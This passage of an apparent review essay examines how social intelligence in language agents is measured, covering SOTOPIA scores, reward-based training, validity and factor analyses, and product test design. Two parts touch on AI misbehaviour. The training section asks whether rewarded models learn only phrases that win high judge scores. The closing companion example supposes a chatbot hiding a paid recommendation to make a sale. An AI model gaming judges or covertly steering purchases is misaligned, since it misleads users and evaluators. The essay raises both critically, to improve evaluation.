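| Relationship | −5 to 5 | Improving or harming the relationship | 0.56 | 0.49 |
| Believability | 0 to 10 | Acting naturally and in character | 0.45 | 0.27 |
| Social rules | −10 to 0 | Breaking norms or laws | 0.33 | 0.42 |
| Knowledge | 0 to 10 | Learning new and important facts | 0.33 | 0.19 |
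| Secrets | −10 to 0 | Giving away private facts | 0.22 | Not reported |

GPT-4 was a fairly good judge of goals but much weaker on knowledge and secrets, the two dimensions closest to information sharing. The workers agreed only moderately with one another, at 0.50 after correction for chance. GPT-4 often gave higher scores than the workers did for secrets and social rules, so it may have overlooked leaks that a person would notice.

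The other dimensions match the three behavioural skills only roughly. Goals and material benefit mostly involve influence, as in bargaining, but some goals, such as finding a mutual friend, require sharing facts. The relationship dimension is closest to open-domain conversation, although the characters always have something else to achieve.

### What an average hides

Researchers often report a single overall score, which *SOTOPIA-π* (2024) defines as the plain average of the seven dimensions. With the original ranges, this score can run from −30/7 to 40/7, or about −4.3 to 5.7. *Adaptive Social Learning via Mode Policy Optimization for Language Agents* (2025) instead gives −25/7 to 45/7, which would be right if one of the −5 to 5 scales ran from 0 to 10. An overall score of 3 therefore converts to 73% on the original range but 66% on the other.

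Two very different performances can also have the same average.

| | Goal | Relationship | Material benefit | Social rules | Believability | Secrets | Knowledge | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agent A | 9 | 1 | 2 | 0 | 9 | 0 | 0 | 3 |
| Agent B | 4 | 3 | 2 | 0 | 9 | −2 | 5 | 3 |

Agent A achieved nearly all of its goal but learned nothing. Agent B fell well short of its goal and revealed part of a secret, but it learned a lot and got on better with its partner. A company that needed a negotiator would want A, while one that needed an interviewer might prefer B if B could be trained to keep secrets.

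In practice, some dimensions hardly affect the average. Among the four models in the 2023 study, GPT-4 scored highest on most dimensions and MPT-30b-chat lowest. Goals and believability together made up about two thirds of the gap between their averages. Their scores for secrets and social rules differed by less than 0.1, so the average was almost no guide to which model was more discreet.

Averaging also obscured the study's main difference between GPT-4 and people, which was in their goal scores. On 20 difficult tasks, people scored 5.95 for goals when they played against GPT-4, and GPT-4 scored 4.85 against people. No other dimension showed a significant difference, and averaging all seven shrinks people's lead from 1.1 points to about 0.1. One possible reason for the lead, based on the transcripts, is that GPT-4, as a buyer with a target of $454, sometimes opened by offering exactly $454,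 so any haggling took it over the target. A person with the same target opened at $400.

In *NICE*, Qi, Jiang and colleagues (2026) avoided the problem by writing each question to test one narrow ability. The test has 137 questions, all set in Chinese contexts, covering 34 abilities. Each question involves ranking three possible replies from best to worst. Five models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7, averaged 75.1% correct, compared with 70.4% for 14 people. But the models were consistently weak on communication, especially multi-turn conversation, nonverbal communication and synchrony. The scores for individual abilities are rough because there are only about four questions for each. The models also only had to recognise good replies, so the test doesn't measure how well they hold a conversation.

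### Difficult partners

SOTOPIA's characters usually say what they mean. *Social Veil* (Xuan, Wang and colleagues, 2026) made one of them harder to talk to. Depending on the encounter, this character was vague ("It might work… you know what I mean"), culturally indirect (saying "We'll think about it" to mean no) or too upset to explain itself. GPT-4o-mini played the difficult character, and GPT-4o judged 180 encounters of each kind. The table shows the scores when GPT-4o-mini also played the other character.

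| Partner | Goal (0 to 10) | Relationship (−5 to 5) | Mutual understanding (1 to 5) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 7.60 | 3.41 | 4.56 |
| Vague | 5.61 | 1.91 | 1.76 |
| Culturally indirect | 5.35 | 1.95 | 2.41 |
| Upset | 5.25 | 1.61 | 2.03 |

Among the kinds of difficulty, vagueness lowered the scores for mutual understanding the most, and strong emotion lowered the relationship scores the most. This is some evidence that the scores measure different things. But every kind of difficulty lowered every score, as we would expect if the skills were also connected. The low relationship scores may also partly reflect the partner's behaviour, since even a tactful person can struggle to get closer to someone who refuses to explain what is wrong.

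Telling the models to ask clarifying questions and paraphrase barely helped, and training them on successful conversations helped only a little. The other three models were small open ones with 4 to 8 billion parameters, so stronger models might do better.

### Training for goals

Several groups have trained models to do better on SOTOPIA, mostly by rewarding them for reaching their goals. Wang, Chong and colleagues (2026), in *Enhancing Social Intelligence in LLMs with Hierarchical Reasoning and Utterance-Level Goal Rewarding*, had a model judge estimate the goal score before and after each message. If the score starts at s and rises by g points, the reward is

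(1 + g / (10 − s)) / 2

A message that raises the score from 6 to 8 earns 0.75, and one that raises it from 2 to 4 earns 0.625, because the first closes a larger share of the remaining gap. Since the judge's scores can vary even for nearly identical messages, the method rewards the model for following its own strategy when several possible replies have similar scores. A small Qwen model trained this way scored 7.32% higher than GPT-4o on goals. The paper raises the question of whether such training teaches social reasoning or only phrases that win high scores.

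Gong, Xu and colleagues (2026) also wanted conversations to use fewer words in *Towards Communication-Efficient Social Intelligence in Language Agents*. Their method, TACT, takes a message from the model and produces two alternatives. One says the same thing more briefly, and the other may change the approach. A simulated partner replies to each version. TACT then estimates how far each exchange advances the goal, divides this by the number of tokens in the message, and uses the best alternative to guide training. An alternative that advances the goal by 0.5 in 20 tokens would score higher than one that advances it by 0.6 in 30.

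The table compares TACT with the untrained model and with SDPO, an earlier method that trains on preferred stretches of conversation.

| | Goal | Relationship | Average of all seven | Tokens per conversation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained Qwen3.5-4B | 4.33 | −0.19 | 2.09 | 300 |
| SDPO | 5.28 | 1.49 | 2.79 | 436 |
| TACT | 5.61 | 0.82 | 2.71 | 281 |

TACT was best at reaching goals, while SDPO was best for relationships and had the higher average. TACT used far fewer tokens than SDPO, but its conversations took slightly more turns than the untrained model's (14.2 against 13.1), so its partner had to reply more often. On the hardest scenarios, TACT's relationship score was −0.49, so its conversations slightly harmed the relationship on average. Three model judges agreed that TACT was best at reaching goals, but the study did not compare their scores with people's.

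Training can improve both rapport and goal achievement. Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *SocialRL*, rewarded four small models for both, giving more weight to rapport early in the conversation and to the goal in the middle. Both scores improved for all four. Against one opponent, the share of goals Gemma-3-4B reached rose from 22.0% to 42.4%, and its relationship score rose from −10.6 to 10.6 on a scale where zero means no change.

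### An argument for separate skills

These results bear on an argument that information sharing, social influence and open-domain conversation are separate abilities:

1. Success means something different for each skill.
2. A model's rank on one skill does not predict its rank on another.
3. A change to a model can improve one skill without improving another.
4. So the three skills are separate abilities.

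The first premise is true by definition, but it only weakly supports the conclusion. Multiplication and division problems also have different right answers, but nobody concludes from this that pupils need two unrelated talents.

The evidence for the second premise is mixed. *SocialRL* tested Qwen3-8B and Qwen2.5-7B against three Qwen opponents. Against each opponent, before training, Qwen3-8B reached its goals more often than Qwen2.5-7B but had worse relationship scores. Training improved both models without changing that pattern.

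*Can Agents Read the Room?* (Wan, Wu and colleagues, 2026) found a similar split among seven newer models acting out scenes based on the television series *Friends*. GPT-5.4 ranked last at keeping to its assigned manner but second at achieving its goal, behind Claude Sonnet 4.6. It was also last or second to last at adjusting to the other characters' signals. Across the seven models, the rank correlation between keeping to the assigned manner and achieving the goal is about 0.29. Without GPT-5.4 it rises to 0.71, so the weak correlation depends heavily on one model.

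The PerSo benchmark uses the same Reddit threads to test how well models understand the original poster and how well they judge persuasiveness. DeepSeek-V4-Pro was the best of three DeepSeek models at predicting what the poster would believe, feel and intend, but the worst at picking the reply that had changed their mind. Zamani and colleagues suggest that the model has a specific weakness in comparing arguments. Across all 15 model versions, however, their figures give a correlation of about 0.54 between predicting beliefs and picking the winning reply. The two abilities are therefore related, but the correlation is too low for them to be a single ability measured without error.

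The original SOTOPIA results are evidence against the premise. GPT-4, GPT-3.5, Llama 2 and MPT ranked in that order on five of the seven dimensions, including goals, relationships and knowledge. But the models differed greatly in general ability, which could have produced the same order on almost any test.

The third premise has better support. Compared with SDPO, TACT raised goal scores and lowered relationship scores. In the petition experiments, one of the best prompts for changing opinions was the worst for getting signatures, although both outcomes are forms of social influence. But improving one score does not always mean improving a separate ability. For example, forcing agents to state every fact greatly raised their HiddenBench scores, but it changed their behaviour more than their ability.

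### Different skills or different methods?

The main objection to the argument is that researchers usually test the three skills by different methods. A program checks the answers in information sharing, while someone judges the quality of open-domain conversation. A model that does well on the first and badly on the second may be good at conversation but score badly because the judge dislikes how it talks.

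Random error can also make one ability look like two. If two tests have reliabilities r₁ and r₂ (the share of the variation in their scores that is not random error), then

observed correlation = true correlation × √(r₁ × r₂)

Two tests of exactly the same ability, each with a reliability of 0.5, would correlate at only 0.5.

One way to answer the objection is to compare scores from the same judge and the same conversations. Gong and colleagues report scores on all seven dimensions for eight training and prompting methods, so we can rank the methods on each dimension and see how well the rankings agree. The hardest scenarios in the second column are also part of the full set.

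| Rank correlation between | All scenarios | Hardest scenarios |
|---|---|---|
| Goal and relationship | 0.71 | −0.33 |
| Goal and knowledge | 0.69 | −0.42 |
| Relationship and knowledge | 0.98 | 0.85 |

Across all the scenarios, methods that were good at one thing tended to be good at the others. But when the characters' interests clashed, the methods that achieved the most goals were no longer the ones with the best relationships. This may be because getting on well with the other person is the best way to get what you want in a friendly scenario.

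With only eight methods, the change could be due to chance. The two methods that produced the most text came first and second on both relationship and knowledge, so those scores may match closely because the judge rewarded length. But the same judge scored the same conversations on every measure, so a difference in testing methods can't explain why the goal and relationship scores diverged.

### Measuring each skill more than once

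In 1959 the psychologists Donald Campbell and Donald Fiske proposed the more general solution of measuring each trait by at least two methods and comparing all the correlations. The invented figures below show how this could work for two skills. One method checks results, such as whether a task succeeded or a person changed their mind. In the other, a model judge rates transcripts.

| | Sharing, by results | Persuasion, by results | Sharing, by judge |
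|---|---|---|---|
| Persuasion, by results | 0.30 | | |
| Sharing, by judge | 0.60 | 0.20 | |
| Persuasion, by judge | 0.20 | 0.55 | 0.70 |

Two measures of the same skill should agree even when their methods differ, which psychologists call convergent validity. The measures here do agree, with correlations of 0.60 for information sharing and 0.55 for persuasion.

Those figures should also be higher than the correlations between different skills. That would be evidence of discriminant validity, meaning that a test of one skill is not simply measuring another. The checked results pass, because those for sharing and persuasion correlate at only 0.30. The judge's ratings fail, because those for the two skills correlate at 0.70, more strongly than either correlates with the checked results for the same skill. The judge may be giving high marks to any fluent transcript.

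A researcher who used only the judge's ratings would conclude that sharing and persuasion are nearly the same ability. If the researcher instead measured sharing by results and kept the judge's ratings for persuasion, the correlation would be 0.20 and the two would seem almost unrelated. Neither analysis alone would show how much of the result came from the method of measurement.

Zamani and colleagues made a very small comparison of this kind. Their three human participants took the PerSo test and filled in the Tromsø Social Intelligence Scale, a questionnaire about their own abilities. The participants ranked in the same order on picking the persuasive reply as on self-rated social skills, but two unrelated rankings of three people have a one-in-six chance of matching.

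A useful version for AI would need many more models than most of these studies include. With 15 models, an observed correlation of 0.5 has an approximate 95% confidence interval of −0.02 to 0.81, which ranges from roughly no relationship to a very close one. With 100 models, the interval narrows to 0.34 to 0.63, but even that is too narrow if many of the models are versions of one another.

### The same problem in people

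Psychologists had trouble separating social intelligence from other abilities long before AI chatbots existed. Robert Thorndike and Saul Stein concluded in 1937 that the George Washington University test depended so much on words and ideas that differences in verbal ability obscured differences in social intelligence. In 1978 Daniel Keating compared several written tests of social and academic ability and found that, on average, tests of the same kind correlated less strongly with each other than with tests of the other kind.

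Ford and Tisak had more success in 1983, in a study of more than 600 secondary-school students. They used an interview and ratings by the students themselves, their classmates and their teachers. The social measures formed one group and the academic measures another. Ford and Tisak attributed this to measuring effective behaviour instead of understanding.

However, the academic measures were grades and test scores, so the methods differed as well as the abilities. Herbert Marlowe's 1986 study has a similar weakness. It found social abilities independent of verbal and abstract intelligence, but measured them mainly with self-report questionnaires. People's ratings of their own social skills might be unrelated to their verbal intelligence even if their actual skills are related to it.

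In 1995 Wong, Day and colleagues used Campbell and Fiske's approach and separated social perception and effective social behaviour from each other and from academic ability. Their evidence is better because it doesn't rely on a single method for each ability. It supports the distinction between understanding people and acting well among them, but it doesn't show that sharing information, influencing people and keeping up a friendship are three separate abilities.

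The human model behind the six competencies that Mathur and colleagues list doesn't settle this either. It includes only five of them, and Mathur and colleagues added the sixth, social interaction.

### Factor analyses of language models

Factor analysis checks whether a few underlying variables, called factors, could explain the correlations among many tests. *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (2026) applied it to 156 models and ten standard benchmarks and found that a single factor explained 75% of the variation. *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (2026) describes a similar result from Ilić and Gignac, whose general factor explained 65.6% and whose tests had an average pairwise correlation of 0.73.

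These findings make it plausible that a general ability also underlies much of social skill, but they don't establish it, because the ten benchmarks are standard tests of general capability, not of live social interaction. In addition, a sample that runs from tiny models to huge ones could produce a strong general factor even if abilities varied independently among models of the same size. Similarly, height correlates strongly with vocabulary among children aged 4 to 14 because older children are taller and know more words.

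*From Benchmarks to Skills* (2025) reports eight factors rather than a single one, including a factor for social and ethical judgement. But the analysis used varimax, a method that keeps the factors uncorrelated, so it can describe how benchmarks group together but can't show that the underlying abilities are independent.

Wang and colleagues argue in *SocialArena* that social intelligence is largely independent of problem-solving. On their test, GLM-5 did much worse than Claude Sonnet 4.5 despite similar results in areas such as coding, and Qwen3.5-397B likewise trailed Qwen3-Max. These cases are good evidence that coding ability isn't enough for social intelligence. But "largely independent" is too strong, because the smaller models also ranked lowest on the social test.

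These studies suggest that general ability raises most social scores, but that training and circumstances can still make particular scores diverge. The evidence for separate skills is strongest for reaching a goal and maintaining a relationship when the two conflict. The evidence that all three skills are separate is much weaker, because none of these studies measures all three in the same models by more than one method. The studies also don't include Claude Fable 5.2, GPT-6.2 Astra or Gemini 4.

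### A tutor and a companion

Developers have to choose their tests before a full set of correlations is available. Because the skills might be separate, it is safer to measure each one the product needs. The table applies this to a maths tutor and to a companion chatbot that sometimes recommends things to buy.

| Skill | Tutor | Companion |
|---|---|---|
| Information sharing | Does it find out what the pupil has misunderstood? | Does it disclose the price and who paid for the recommendation? |
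| Social influence | Do pupils practise more than those in a control group? | How many more people buy the product than when they see a plain listing? |
| Open-domain conversation | Are pupils comfortable enough to admit that they are lost? | Do people still value its company months later, and are they better off? |

Suppose a pupil adds 1/2 and 1/3 and gets 2/5. A tutor that is good at elicitation asks how they did it and learns that they added the tops and the bottoms separately. A friendly tutor that never asks may keep the pupil cheerful while they continue to get answers wrong. A tutor that immediately gives the answer, 5/6, shares a correct fact and completes the exercise, but the pupil may make the same mistake tomorrow. So even good scores on all three skills wouldn't replace giving the pupil a maths test a few weeks later.

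With the companion, one skill can make another more dangerous. Suppose someone who has just moved to a new town talks to it every evening, and it recommends a £60 heated propagator from a company that pays its developer. The person may buy the propagator because they trust the companion, even if their windowsill would do just as well. If the companion's private goal were to make the sale, the purchase would raise its SOTOPIA goal score, and pleasant conversation could raise its relationship score. In a plain average, those gains could outweigh the penalty for hiding the payment. The developer should therefore report disclosure separately and treat a hidden payment as a failure, even if the person enjoys talking to the companion.
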